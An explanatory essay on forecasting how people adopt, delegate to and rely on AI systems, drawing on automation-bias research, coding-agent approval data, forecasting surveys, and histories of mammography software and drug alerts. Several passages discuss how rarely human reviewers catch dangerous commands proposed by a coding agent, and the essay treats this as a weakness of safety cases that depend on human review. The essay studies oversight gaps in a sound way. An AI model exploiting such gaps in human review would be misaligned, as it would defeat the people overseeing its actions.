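# Forecasting how people will delegate to and rely on AI systems

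## What adoption, delegation and reliance mean

Forecasting reliance on AI means predicting how many people will use AI systems, how much work they will hand over, how often they will act on the output, and how often they will notice when it is wrong. Capability forecasts instead predict what a system can do when tested. Researchers studied how people use and rely on automation in cockpits, ships and factories long before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work.

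Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write code and run commands on a developer's machine. Until August 2026, the default settings, as Anthropic described them in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, required the developer to approve every file write and shell command. A developer who asked the agent to fix a failing test might approve dozens of commands in an afternoon, whether or not she read them.

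A forecaster can ask four things about her. Adoption is whether she uses the agent at all, and for what share of her work. Delegation is what she hands over and how far the agent can go before she looks at its work. Reliance is whether she acts on what it produces. Her detection rate is the share of its errors she catches.

A person's adoption, delegation and reliance can each be high or low separately. For example, a user may run an agent every day, keep every permission prompt switched on, and approve every request without reading it. Her settings look cautious, but she catches almost none of the agent's errors.

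The same person may also delegate more on some tasks than on others. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai lets the agent run without his approval on all his own coding, often in three or four sessions at once. When the agent reviews other people's code on his behalf, he goes back to checking each review himself. Delegation can also change without the user deciding anything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, new sessions on three of the company's plans would start in a mode where an automated classifier checks each command instead of the user. Users who had already chosen a default kept it. For everyone else on those plans, the new default gave the agent more freedom.

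### Why a survey of trust does not measure reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later work on reliance still builds on, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In the review's account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

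People can also rely on a system they distrust. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a judge who distrusts COMPAS, a system that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The judge may still base a sentence on the score, because there is no other information to use or because doing so shifts responsibility away from the judge.

Software developers show the same split. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of more than 49,000 people, summarised in *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), use went up while trust went down. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 84% were using AI tools or planning to, up from 76% a year earlier, while 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy and 33% trusted it. A forecast of use based on the trust question would have got the direction wrong. The 84% isn't a clean measure of adoption, since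 it includes people who only plan to use the tools; 47% reported using them daily. Neither number shows how much developers rely on the tools. A developer who distrusts the output may check every line of it or merge it without checking.

Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment that measured attitude and behaviour in the same people. Eighty students flew simulated flights, tracking a target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended which button to press. Skitka's team told this group that the gauges were always right and the aid was sometimes wrong. The aid's directives were correct 94% of the time, but these students estimated about 82%, so they would have appeared mildly sceptical on a questionnaire. Yet when the gauges or the map contradicted the aid's directives, which happened six times, the students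 followed the aid an average of 3.92 times.

Attitudes still mattered in that experiment, as students who believed that following the aid made them more accurate made more errors with it. This fits Lee and See's position that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. A trust survey is weak evidence about reliance and cannot replace observing what people accept.

### The two error rates

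Accepting an AI system's output is the right thing to do when the output is right. Measures of reliance therefore have to separate the cases by whether the AI was correct:

- over-reliance = P(accept | AI wrong), the share of wrong outputs that the person accepts
- under-reliance = P(reject | AI right), the share of right outputs that the person rejects

The vertical bar means "given that". If a person can catch an error only by rejecting the output, and rejects wrong outputs because they are wrong, the detection rate is 1 minus over-reliance.

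Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer reviews 100 outputs, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She accepts | 76 | 14 | 90 |
| She rejects | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Her over-reliance is 14/20, or 70%. Her under-reliance is 4/80, or 5%. Her detection rate is 6/20, or 30%.

Suppose a colleague never reads the outputs and rejects one in ten at random. He will accept about 72 of the right outputs and 18 of the wrong ones, so his over-reliance is 90% and his under-reliance is 10%. His acceptance rate is 90%, the same as hers. Software logs this rate automatically, but the rate alone can't be used to distinguish the two people.

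A high approval rate doesn't by itself show over-reliance, because if 99 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and takes this as a sign that many click through by reflex, which may well be true. To measure over-reliance, though, it needed a command it knew to be dangerous, so it planted one in the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, who caught it 13.6% of the time. It also found that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, but this doesn't measure how often they catch bad plans, because people reject plans for many reasons, including having changed their minds about what they want.

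How many errors get through depends on the system as well as the person:

P(error gets through) = P(AI wrong) × P(accept | AI wrong)

In the table, the developer accepts 0.20 × 0.70, or 14 errors in every 100 outputs. If a new model is right 98% of the time and she checks exactly as before, she accepts 1.4. If she checks less carefully and her over-reliance rises to 95%, she accepts 1.9, which is still far fewer than with the old model. That may be a good tradeoff for everyday mistakes, but it is a poor one if the remaining 2% includes a command that deletes a production database.

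Researchers measure over-reliance in different ways. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found ten that count every acceptance of wrong advice. Ten others follow a 2023 scheme in which participants answer alone, see the AI's advice, and then give a final answer. Under that scheme, someone who is wrong both before and after seeing wrong advice is not counted, because the advice may not have affected their answer. Two laboratories could therefore run the same experiment and publish different rates. The 2023 scheme is better for learning how far AI sways people. The share of wrong advice that people accept is more useful for forecasting harm, because a bad command that a developer accepts from an AI runs whether or not she would have written it herself.

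Where the output is a number, Eckhardt and colleagues describe a graded measure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A developer who expects a job to take 10 days, sees an AI estimate of 20 and settles on 16 has a weight of advice of 0.6. Reliance is harder to measure when the AI produces long pieces of text or code. Raees and Papangelis point out that nearly all these measures assume that advice is either right or wrong and that people either accept or reject it. But a 400-line code change can be mostly right, and a developer can accept it and then rewrite a third of it. Anyone measuring reliance on such output has to define beforehand what counts as wrong and what counts as accepting.

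### Commission, omission and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over contrary evidence, or to miss what the system does not flag. Skitka divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. An error of commission is following an automated directive without checking it, or despite information that contradicts it. Our developer makes one when she approves a command to delete a folder while her own screen lists unsaved work in it. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. She makes one when she asks the agent to review her code for security holes, gets an empty list back and ships code that contains a hole.

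The students in Skitka's simulator made both kinds of error. Half of them had no aid, which allows a direct comparison for omissions. On the same six events, which the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average and students without it missed 0.18. Having the aid made them stop looking. They still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid was usually right. People who over-rely on a good system can miss what it fails to flag and still do better on average than they would without it.

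Omissions are hard to measure because the developer has nothing to approve or reject. They fit the table above only if "nothing to report" counts as an output and carrying on without looking counts as accepting it. Approval logs don't record these cases, so an estimate built from logs covers only errors of commission.

Complacency, a related idea, occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010). Permission prompts that arrive in the middle of other work create that situation. Kai's three or four parallel sessions probably do too, whenever he has to judge something in one of them.

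### Matching reliance to reliability

Engineers describe the same failures on a larger scale using terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, and false alarms are a common cause. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground after a faulty navigation system let it drift off course for 24 hours and the crew did not step in. They illustrate disuse with paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers. Disuse is broader than under-reliance as defined above because it includes people who never switch the system on. These people have no outputs to reject, so their disuse is visible only in adoption figures.

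Parasuraman and Riley also use the term "abuse" for when designers and managers automate a function without regard to its effect on the people who must work with the automation.

Lee and See argue that the remedy for misuse and disuse is trust that matches what the system can do, and they describe this match in three ways. Calibration is the overall fit between trust and capability. Resolution is how precisely trust tracks differences in capability. A developer whose confidence barely changes when the agent goes from 80% right to 99% right has poor resolution. Specificity is whether a person trusts the right part of the system at the right time. For example, a developer might let the agent write unit tests unwatched but read every line when it alters a database.

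Matching how often a person accepts a system's output to how often the system is right is not enough, though. A person who accepts 80% of the output of a system that is right 80% of the time looks perfectly calibrated. But if she chooses which outputs to accept at random, she will accept 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones out of every 100. Her over-reliance is 80%, because she accepts 16 of the 20 wrong outputs. To avoid this, she has to tell right outputs from wrong ones case by case, which takes time. Not checking at all can be sensible when the agent is very reliable and its mistakes are minor and reversible.

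### What a usable forecast has to state

Some decisions have to be made before anyone can measure how people rely on a system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers can rarely show that an AI system will never err, so many safety cases include a person who reviews its actions and stops the bad ones. Such a safety case contains a forecast, stated or not, of what share of the bad actions that person will catch.

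A forecaster might predict, with 80% confidence, that in a planted-error test in June 2027, between 5% and 30% of professional developers using the then-current Claude Code with manual approval will reject a clearly destructive shell command. This forecast can be scored because it specifies a population, a task, a system, a date, a measured quantity and a range. "Developers will rely too heavily on coding agents" can't be scored because it leaves out most of these details. If even one is missing, the answer can vary by a large factor.

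The population matters for adoption, delegation and reliance. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Of the 22 experimental studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, so their results may not carry over to radiologists or senior engineers. Behavior also varies by task, since the same Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but 3% of individual commands.

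The system includes its settings as well as its model. A forecast made in July 2026 about how often Claude Code users would approve commands by hand needed a date, because the default had changed for many of them by mid-August. The quantity has to be one that a named party can measure, by a method fixed beforehand. "Use", "daily use" and "use or plan to use" gave very different figures in a single survey of developers, and the detection rate in a planted-error test may differ from the rate in ordinary work.

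Forecasters like to omit the range more than any other part of a forecast. Parasuraman and Riley warned in 1997 that trust, workload and risk all influence whether people use automation, but that these factors interact and individuals differ so much that prediction is difficult. A range with a stated confidence shows that difficulty, which a single number hides. The stated confidence can also be checked over many forecasts, since about eight in ten of the 80% ranges should contain the true value.

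## How well people have predicted AI capability and AI use

The width of a forecast's range should depend on how far off similar forecasts have been. Many people who follow AI think that capability is easier to predict than behaviour. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by the research group Epoch AI, holds a version of this view. He says that models are becoming more impressive about as fast as predicted by people who expect rapid progress, but more useful only about as fast as predicted by people who expect slow progress. One survey supports the view that capability is easier to predict, but several other sets of forecasts count against it. Hardly any of these forecasts concern delegation, reliance or detection rates, the quantities that matter most for a safety case.

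### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, 421 people predicted the state of AI a year later in a survey by the website AI Digest. Most found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X. About three quarters said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

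Five questions were about benchmarks, which are sets of tasks for scoring models. RE-Bench has open-ended machine-learning problems, on which human experts score 1. SWE-bench Verified uses bugs and requests from real software projects, Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions, OSWorld uses simple tasks on a computer, and FrontierMath uses very hard math problems. Four questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The last two were about revenue and public opinion.

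| Question | When people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (later 71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (later 24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity rating to medium | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear rating to high | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
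| OpenAI raises its persuasion rating to high | Medium | 40% chance | No answer |
| OpenAI raises its model autonomy rating to medium | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The medians for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Epoch AI originally recorded the OSWorld outcome as 66.3%, then corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's miss. The worst benchmark forecast was for Cybench, which was 20 points off. Based on the reasons some respondents gave, Epoch AI's analyst suspects that many thought the tasks were hard without looking at the trend in scores. Part of the error came from others who wrongly expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because such scores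 might bring scrutiny.

The FrontierMath result also involved some luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the top score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was around 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and around 10% too high among those who answered after it. About two thirds answered after it, based on the counts in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, and the combined median was very close to the actual result.

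### How much the survey can support

The survey covers one year, and only two of its questions with numerical answers are about anything other than benchmarks. Neither measures behaviour in the sense used here. One is about revenue, which depends on prices as well as on how much people use AI, and the other is about public concern, which is an attitude.

The revenue forecast also started from an outdated baseline. The $4.7 billion that AI Digest showed forecasters used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total by the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster in effect predicted that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4. Applying that factor to the correct baseline gives about $22 billion, which is still well short of the actual $30.4 billion but removes about 40% of the error. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, which was almost fivefold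 in a year.

Which forecast was worst also depends on the scale, partly because a benchmark score can't exceed 100% while revenue has no ceiling. Someone who predicts 62% on Cybench can be at most 38 points too low. If we count the tasks that models fail instead, the Cybench forecast looks about as bad as the revenue forecast. People expected models to fail 38% of the tasks and they failed 18%, so the forecast was off by a factor of 2.1, compared with 1.9 for revenue. The forecast of public concern was off by only 1.4 percentage points, but that was a factor of more than three.

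Ranges avoid this problem, because a range either contains the outcome or doesn't, whatever the unit. About a third of the respondents gave 80% ranges. These contained the outcome 87% of the time for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% for OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench. The figure was 73% for public concern, which is within the spread of the benchmarks, and 58% for revenue, clearly the worst. But the 111 revenue ranges were all forecasts of the same surprising outcome, so they are much closer to one test than to 111.

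### Forecasts that underestimated capability

The 169 forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament generally underestimated progress on four measures of AI capability. Some were experts in the subjects concerned, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting competitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored their forecasts on the 38 questions that had answers by 2025. Language models did much better than most participants expected on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. AI systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Across these four outcomes, experts had given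 what happened an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

The same people who underestimated what AI could do overestimated how fast industry would build an expensive green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. These errors fit the idea that uptake lags behind capability, but they don't support the idea that capability is easier to forecast than uptake.

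More recent forecasts have also underestimated capability. The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. By the time the institute published these forecasts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%. The set was small (15 problems, by one reader's count), so a few lucky solutions could move the score a lot.

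Panelists made a similar mistake in spring 2026 about the length of software tasks that AI can complete. The research organisation METR measures length by the time a human expert would need, and the figures here are for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. The best model's figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

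The AI Digest respondents may have done so much better because they expected fast progress and progress was fast. But respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 scored at least as well as those who expected them sooner, which is some evidence against this explanation. Neither group alone supports a confident conclusion, but together they suggest that people can sometimes predict benchmark scores a year ahead and that their predictions can also prove badly wrong within weeks.

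### Businesses that forecast their own AI use

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to be using it in the next six months. In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, Highfill and Samuels compared the share of firms expecting to use AI with the share that reported using it six months later. On average, the two shares were within 2 percentage points of each other, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*.

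Firms at first overestimated how fast AI use would grow. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share of firms using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed's report on the paper. For a short period after that, use grew faster than firms expected. By the end of 2025, their expectations were close to the outcome. Just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% reported using it in the second quarter of 2026. Firms may have learned to judge their own plans better, although Highfill and Samuels want a longer data series before concluding that.

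An error of 2 points is less impressive when few firms use AI. Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, puts the share at 4.6% at the start of 2024 and 10% in September 2025, a rise of about 1.6 points every six months. A forecast of no change would therefore also have been within about 2 points on average. But firms' expectations began to climb in August 2024, while actual use was still growing at its old rate, and use sped up about six months later. Extending the trend in August 2024 would have missed that acceleration. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, likewise found that about 9% of firms at the start of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and that actual use matched this by the end of June.

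These comparisons use totals, so a firm that planned to adopt AI and didn't cancels out one that adopted it without planning to. They don't show that any particular firm knows what it will do. Accuracy varied greatly between industries, and in late 2025 firms in finance and professional services still expected less growth than they later reported. A firm also has an advantage over outside forecasters, because it may already have bought the software.

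Firms had more trouble foreseeing what AI would do for them. Highfill and Samuels compared the reasons early adopters gave for using AI in 2016 to 2018 with later production data from their industries, and often found no clear link. For example, industries where firms had wanted to automate labour didn't show a statistically significant relative fall in labour's contribution to output growth. Some firms may still have got what they wanted without it showing up in industry-level data.

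### LEAP's forecasts of AI-assisted work

Experts surveyed for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) predicted what share of US work hours generative AI would assist, as estimated by a survey that economists run with the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Their median forecasts were 4% for the end of 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030. The median member of the public predicted 10% for 2030.

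The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the survey's figure rose from 4.1% to 6.3% by the second quarter of 2026. The 4.1% is for the fourth quarter of 2024, when the series begins in the St. Louis Fed's *Real-Time Population Survey* listing. So the experts' forecast for the end of 2025 was slightly below the level workers had already reached a year earlier.

The experts didn't know this, because the question gave them a baseline of 2.0% for September 2024. That was the midpoint of the 0.5–3.5% range in the first version of the economists' study, which VentureBeat's *Generative AI adoption surpasses early PC and internet usage, study finds* reported at the time. The question's background gave a newer range of 1.3–5.4%, whose midpoint is about 3.4%. The economists later revised the range again, to 1.6–6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use its midpoint of 4.1%.

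The experts predicted that the share of AI-assisted hours would double by the end of 2025 from the baseline they saw. It had grown by only about half by mid-2026. A straight line between the two published figures gives about 5.6% for the end of 2025. TechInformed reports a St. Louis Fed estimate of 5.2% for January and February 2026, which may use a slightly different measure. By either figure, the experts predicted too low a level and too high a growth rate, and the two errors partly cancelled.

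It's too early to score the later forecasts. If the share keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each quarter, it will reach about 8.5% at the end of 2027 and 13% at the end of 2030. If it keeps growing by the same percentage, it will reach about 9.7% and 23%. The experts' median forecast of 18% for 2030 is between these two projections. But 18% is nine times the baseline they saw, and nine times the corrected baseline would be 37%. We can't tell from the median whether they were thinking of a level or a growth rate, so if the forecast turns out to be correct, that might be partly because the baseline was wrong.

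### METR's 2025 trial with software developers

Even people who use AI every day can be wrong about how much it helps them. Becker, Rush and colleagues ran a randomised trial for METR between February and June 2025 (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The 16 developers they recruited had worked on large, established open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real bugs and feature requests and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The 246 tasks took an average of two hours each.

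When the rules allowed AI, the developers could use any tool or none. They mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took. The measured effect was:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. It increased their time by 19%, but after the study they still believed that AI had cut it by 20%.

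Outside experts did worse. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%. Becker's team had given both groups a detailed description of the trial and offered up to $50 for an accurate answer.

The trial is a poor guide to what current coding agents do. It covered 16 people using tools from early 2025 on code they knew unusually well, and Becker and colleagues warned that later models might speed up developers even in the same setting. It still matters as a record of forecasting, because no group's average forecast got the direction right, and the developers' experience with the tools didn't correct their mistake. The St. Louis Fed series on time saved by AI also depends on workers' own estimates, so it could contain the same kind of error.

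The trial also shows why a forecaster shouldn't infer use from usefulness. The developers used the AI tools even though the tools slowed them down, presumably because they thought the tools were helping. A forecaster who had known about the slowdown in advance, and had assumed that the developers would act on it, would have wrongly predicted that they'd leave the tools switched off.

### Why behaviour may be harder to predict

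Forecasting how people will use AI usually requires predicting what they will do with a system as well as what the system can do. Experts seem to disagree more about the effects of AI capabilities than about the capabilities themselves. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' disagreement about those effects came mostly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI would progress. Experts who disagree can't all be right, but their disagreement doesn't prove that their forecasts are bad.

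Measures of how people use AI are hard to repeat. Researchers can run a benchmark on a new model the day it comes out and compare the score with last year's. Benchmarks change too (OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025), but measures of behaviour are usually less stable. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking firms about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about any business function, and reported use almost doubled. METR had trouble recruiting developers when it tried to continue its productivity research in 2026. Adoption is the easiest to measure consistently, because surveyors can keep asking the same question. Delegation and reliance are harder because they depend on the product and the task, which both keep changing. Companies could solve much of the problem for detection rates by regularly running planted-error tests with comparable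 errors.

The available data also cover short periods. The Census Bureau began asking firms about AI in September 2023, and the series on assisted work hours starts a year later. Detection rates have often been measured only once, as with Anthropic's figure of 13.6%, which leaves no trend to extend. This matters because extending the current trend is a hard forecasting method to beat. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a simple algorithm that did this, and even the median of all their forecasts didn't clearly beat it. Adoption forecasts should improve as the surveys cover more years, but forecasts of delegation and detection rates will improve only if somebody starts collecting the data.

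Changes to defaults, prices and rules can alter behaviour overnight. Delegation is the most exposed to such changes, as Claude Code's change of default in August 2026 shows. Prices and employers' rules can shift adoption just as quickly, and revenue depends directly on prices. A company's decision can even make a forecast impossible to score, as happened to the AI Digest survey's question on persuasion when OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk framework in April 2025. But a forecaster who learns about a decision before it takes effect can make a very good forecast.

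People also differ from each other far more than copies of a model do. Allen reports that about 33% of professional services firms used AI at the end of 2025, compared with 18% of all firms. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) suggests that the reasons some workers adopt AI and others don't may matter as much as what AI can do. Many of these differences average out in a forecast of national adoption, but not in a forecast of the detection rate at a company where three people review an agent's work, because one careless reviewer could let through a large share of the errors.

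Finally, a forecast can change what it predicts. If a company learns from a forecast that its reviewers will probably miss most dangerous commands, it may retrain them or take the decision away from them, and the forecast will then turn out wrong because the company acted on it. A forecast of rapid adoption can also help make itself true, if it persuades managers to buy AI tools so as not to fall behind. Capability forecasts can have similar effects, since AI companies work to raise their scores on benchmarks that people watch. But the problem is greatest for delegation and detection rates inside a single organisation, where the people who read the forecast can change the outcome within days. A forecast for such an organisation should therefore state what it assumes about the review process, and whether it still applies if managers change that process.

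## How earlier decision aids were taken up and used

Surveys of AI use go back only a few years, but people have used decision aids, tools that give a recommendation or score but leave the formal decision to a person, since at least the 1950s. Forecasters can use that history as a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to a new one to provide a starting estimate. Five cases are especially useful: statistical formulas in psychology, software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, drug alerts in hospitals, risk scores in courts, and automation in cockpits and cars. A forecaster could not have predicted how people would use any of these aids from its accuracy.

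### Statistical formulas in psychology

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of predicting human behaviour, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. Grove and Meehl (1996) define both methods in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In the clinical method, a person thinks over the interview notes, test results and history, and perhaps discusses them with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation turns the same data into a prediction.

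Meehl's review favoured the equations, and so did later evidence. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the results of studies on human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

Few clinicians switched to equations, although accuracy favored doing so. Forty-two years after Meehl's book, the subtitle of his paper with Grove still called the question of clinical judgment versus equations a controversy. There is much less evidence on how many clinicians used equations than on how well the equations worked, so this case supports a forecast of slow adoption but not any particular rate.

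One reason may be that clinicians couldn't see the gain in accuracy. Suppose a clinician is right in 60 cases out of 100 and an equation is right in 66. She would have to compare the two over several hundred cases to be confident that the equation was better, and she might wait years to learn how each case turned out. Clinicians also had little incentive to try an equation, since using one was usually voluntary and earned them nothing extra.

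### Mammography software that insurers paid for

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software, which marks areas of a mammogram that may show cancer, spread much faster than Meehl's equations, though the evidence for it was weaker. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1998, and early results were promising. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* describes a study from 2000 in which radiologists had missed 21% of cancers and CAD might have prevented 77% of those misses. In another early study, radiologists found 19.5% more cancers after they started using CAD.

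Fewer than 5% of US users took up computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms at first. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* attributes the later rise to a decision by Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, to pay more for mammograms read with CAD. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* reports that Medicare was doing so by 2002 and that radiologists used CAD on 74% of mammograms by 2008. By 2016, more than 92% of US facilities with digital mammography had CAD, according to *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*. A forecaster who extended the trend from 1998 to 2001 would have missed nearly all of this growth, but could have anticipated it by reading the payment rules.

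Adoption of computer-aided detection for mammograms was high, but radiologists accepted few of its marks. The FDA told them to read each mammogram themselves before looking at the marks. In one study they rejected 97.4% of the marks, but most of the marks were false, so this doesn't show under-reliance.

Fenton and colleagues' 2007 study, the first large one of computer-aided detection (CAD) in ordinary practice, found that CAD made radiologists less accurate overall. Of the 43 facilities they followed from 1998 to 2002, seven introduced CAD. At those seven, specificity, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared, fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, which meant three more false alarms for every 100 women without cancer. Biopsies rose by about 20%, while the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed (4.15 before and 4.20 after).

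In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) studied 271 radiologists and about 324,000 women from 2003 to 2009 and found no improvement with CAD either. Among the radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was lower with it, with an odds ratio of 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). If a radiologist catches 85 cancers out of 100 without CAD, her odds of catching one are 85 to 15, or 5.67. Multiplying by 0.53 gives odds of 3, or about 75 cancers out of 100 with CAD. The confidence interval corresponds to catching between 62 and almost 85, so the loss could be large or close to nothing.

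One possible cause is errors of omission, like those in Skitka's flight simulator. But both studies were observational, and other differences between the mammograms could explain part of the results. Trials of CAD had more favourable results. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, a randomised trial, concluded that one radiologist with CAD could be an alternative to two radiologists. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* cites a review in which adding CAD to a single reader raised sensitivity in most studies, along with the number of women called back. A forecaster in the early 2000s who had seen only the trials would have expected a benefit that didn't appear in American clinics.

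### The Swedish trial of AI in breast screening

European guidelines call for two radiologists to read each mammogram independently (Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2012, *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with newer AI. In the AI group, the software's assessment determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan, and the software also helped them find suspicious areas.

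Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The radiologists also had less reading to do. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher in the AI group, and the top of the confidence interval is just inside that limit. The trial gives good evidence that the AI procedure caught more cancers at screening, but it doesn't establish that the procedure reduced interval cancers.

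The Swedish trial's results are much better than those for CAD in the United States, but it's hard to say why, because the software was better and the Swedish clinics also changed who read which scans. American clinics mostly gave CAD to a radiologist who went on reading alone. The main results don't show how often radiologists accepted the AI's mistakes. If a hospital buys good software and just gives it to a radiologist who reads alone, a forecaster should give some weight to the American experience as well as the Swedish trial.

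### Drug alerts in hospitals

Radiologists could choose not to use CAD even though insurers paid for it, but doctors in most US hospitals cannot choose whether to receive drug alerts. These appear when a doctor orders a drug that may clash with another drug, an allergy or poor kidney function. The alerts came with electronic health records, which spread largely because of tens of billions of dollars in federal stimulus money, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. Some studies linked such systems to reductions in medication errors of up to 81%, so hospitals had reason to expect a lot from them.

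Doctors can usually override an alert by clicking through it, often after choosing a reason from a list. They do so most of the time:

- Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%.
- *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 studies of drug interaction alerts and put the rate at 90%.
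- O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, put it at 79.8%.

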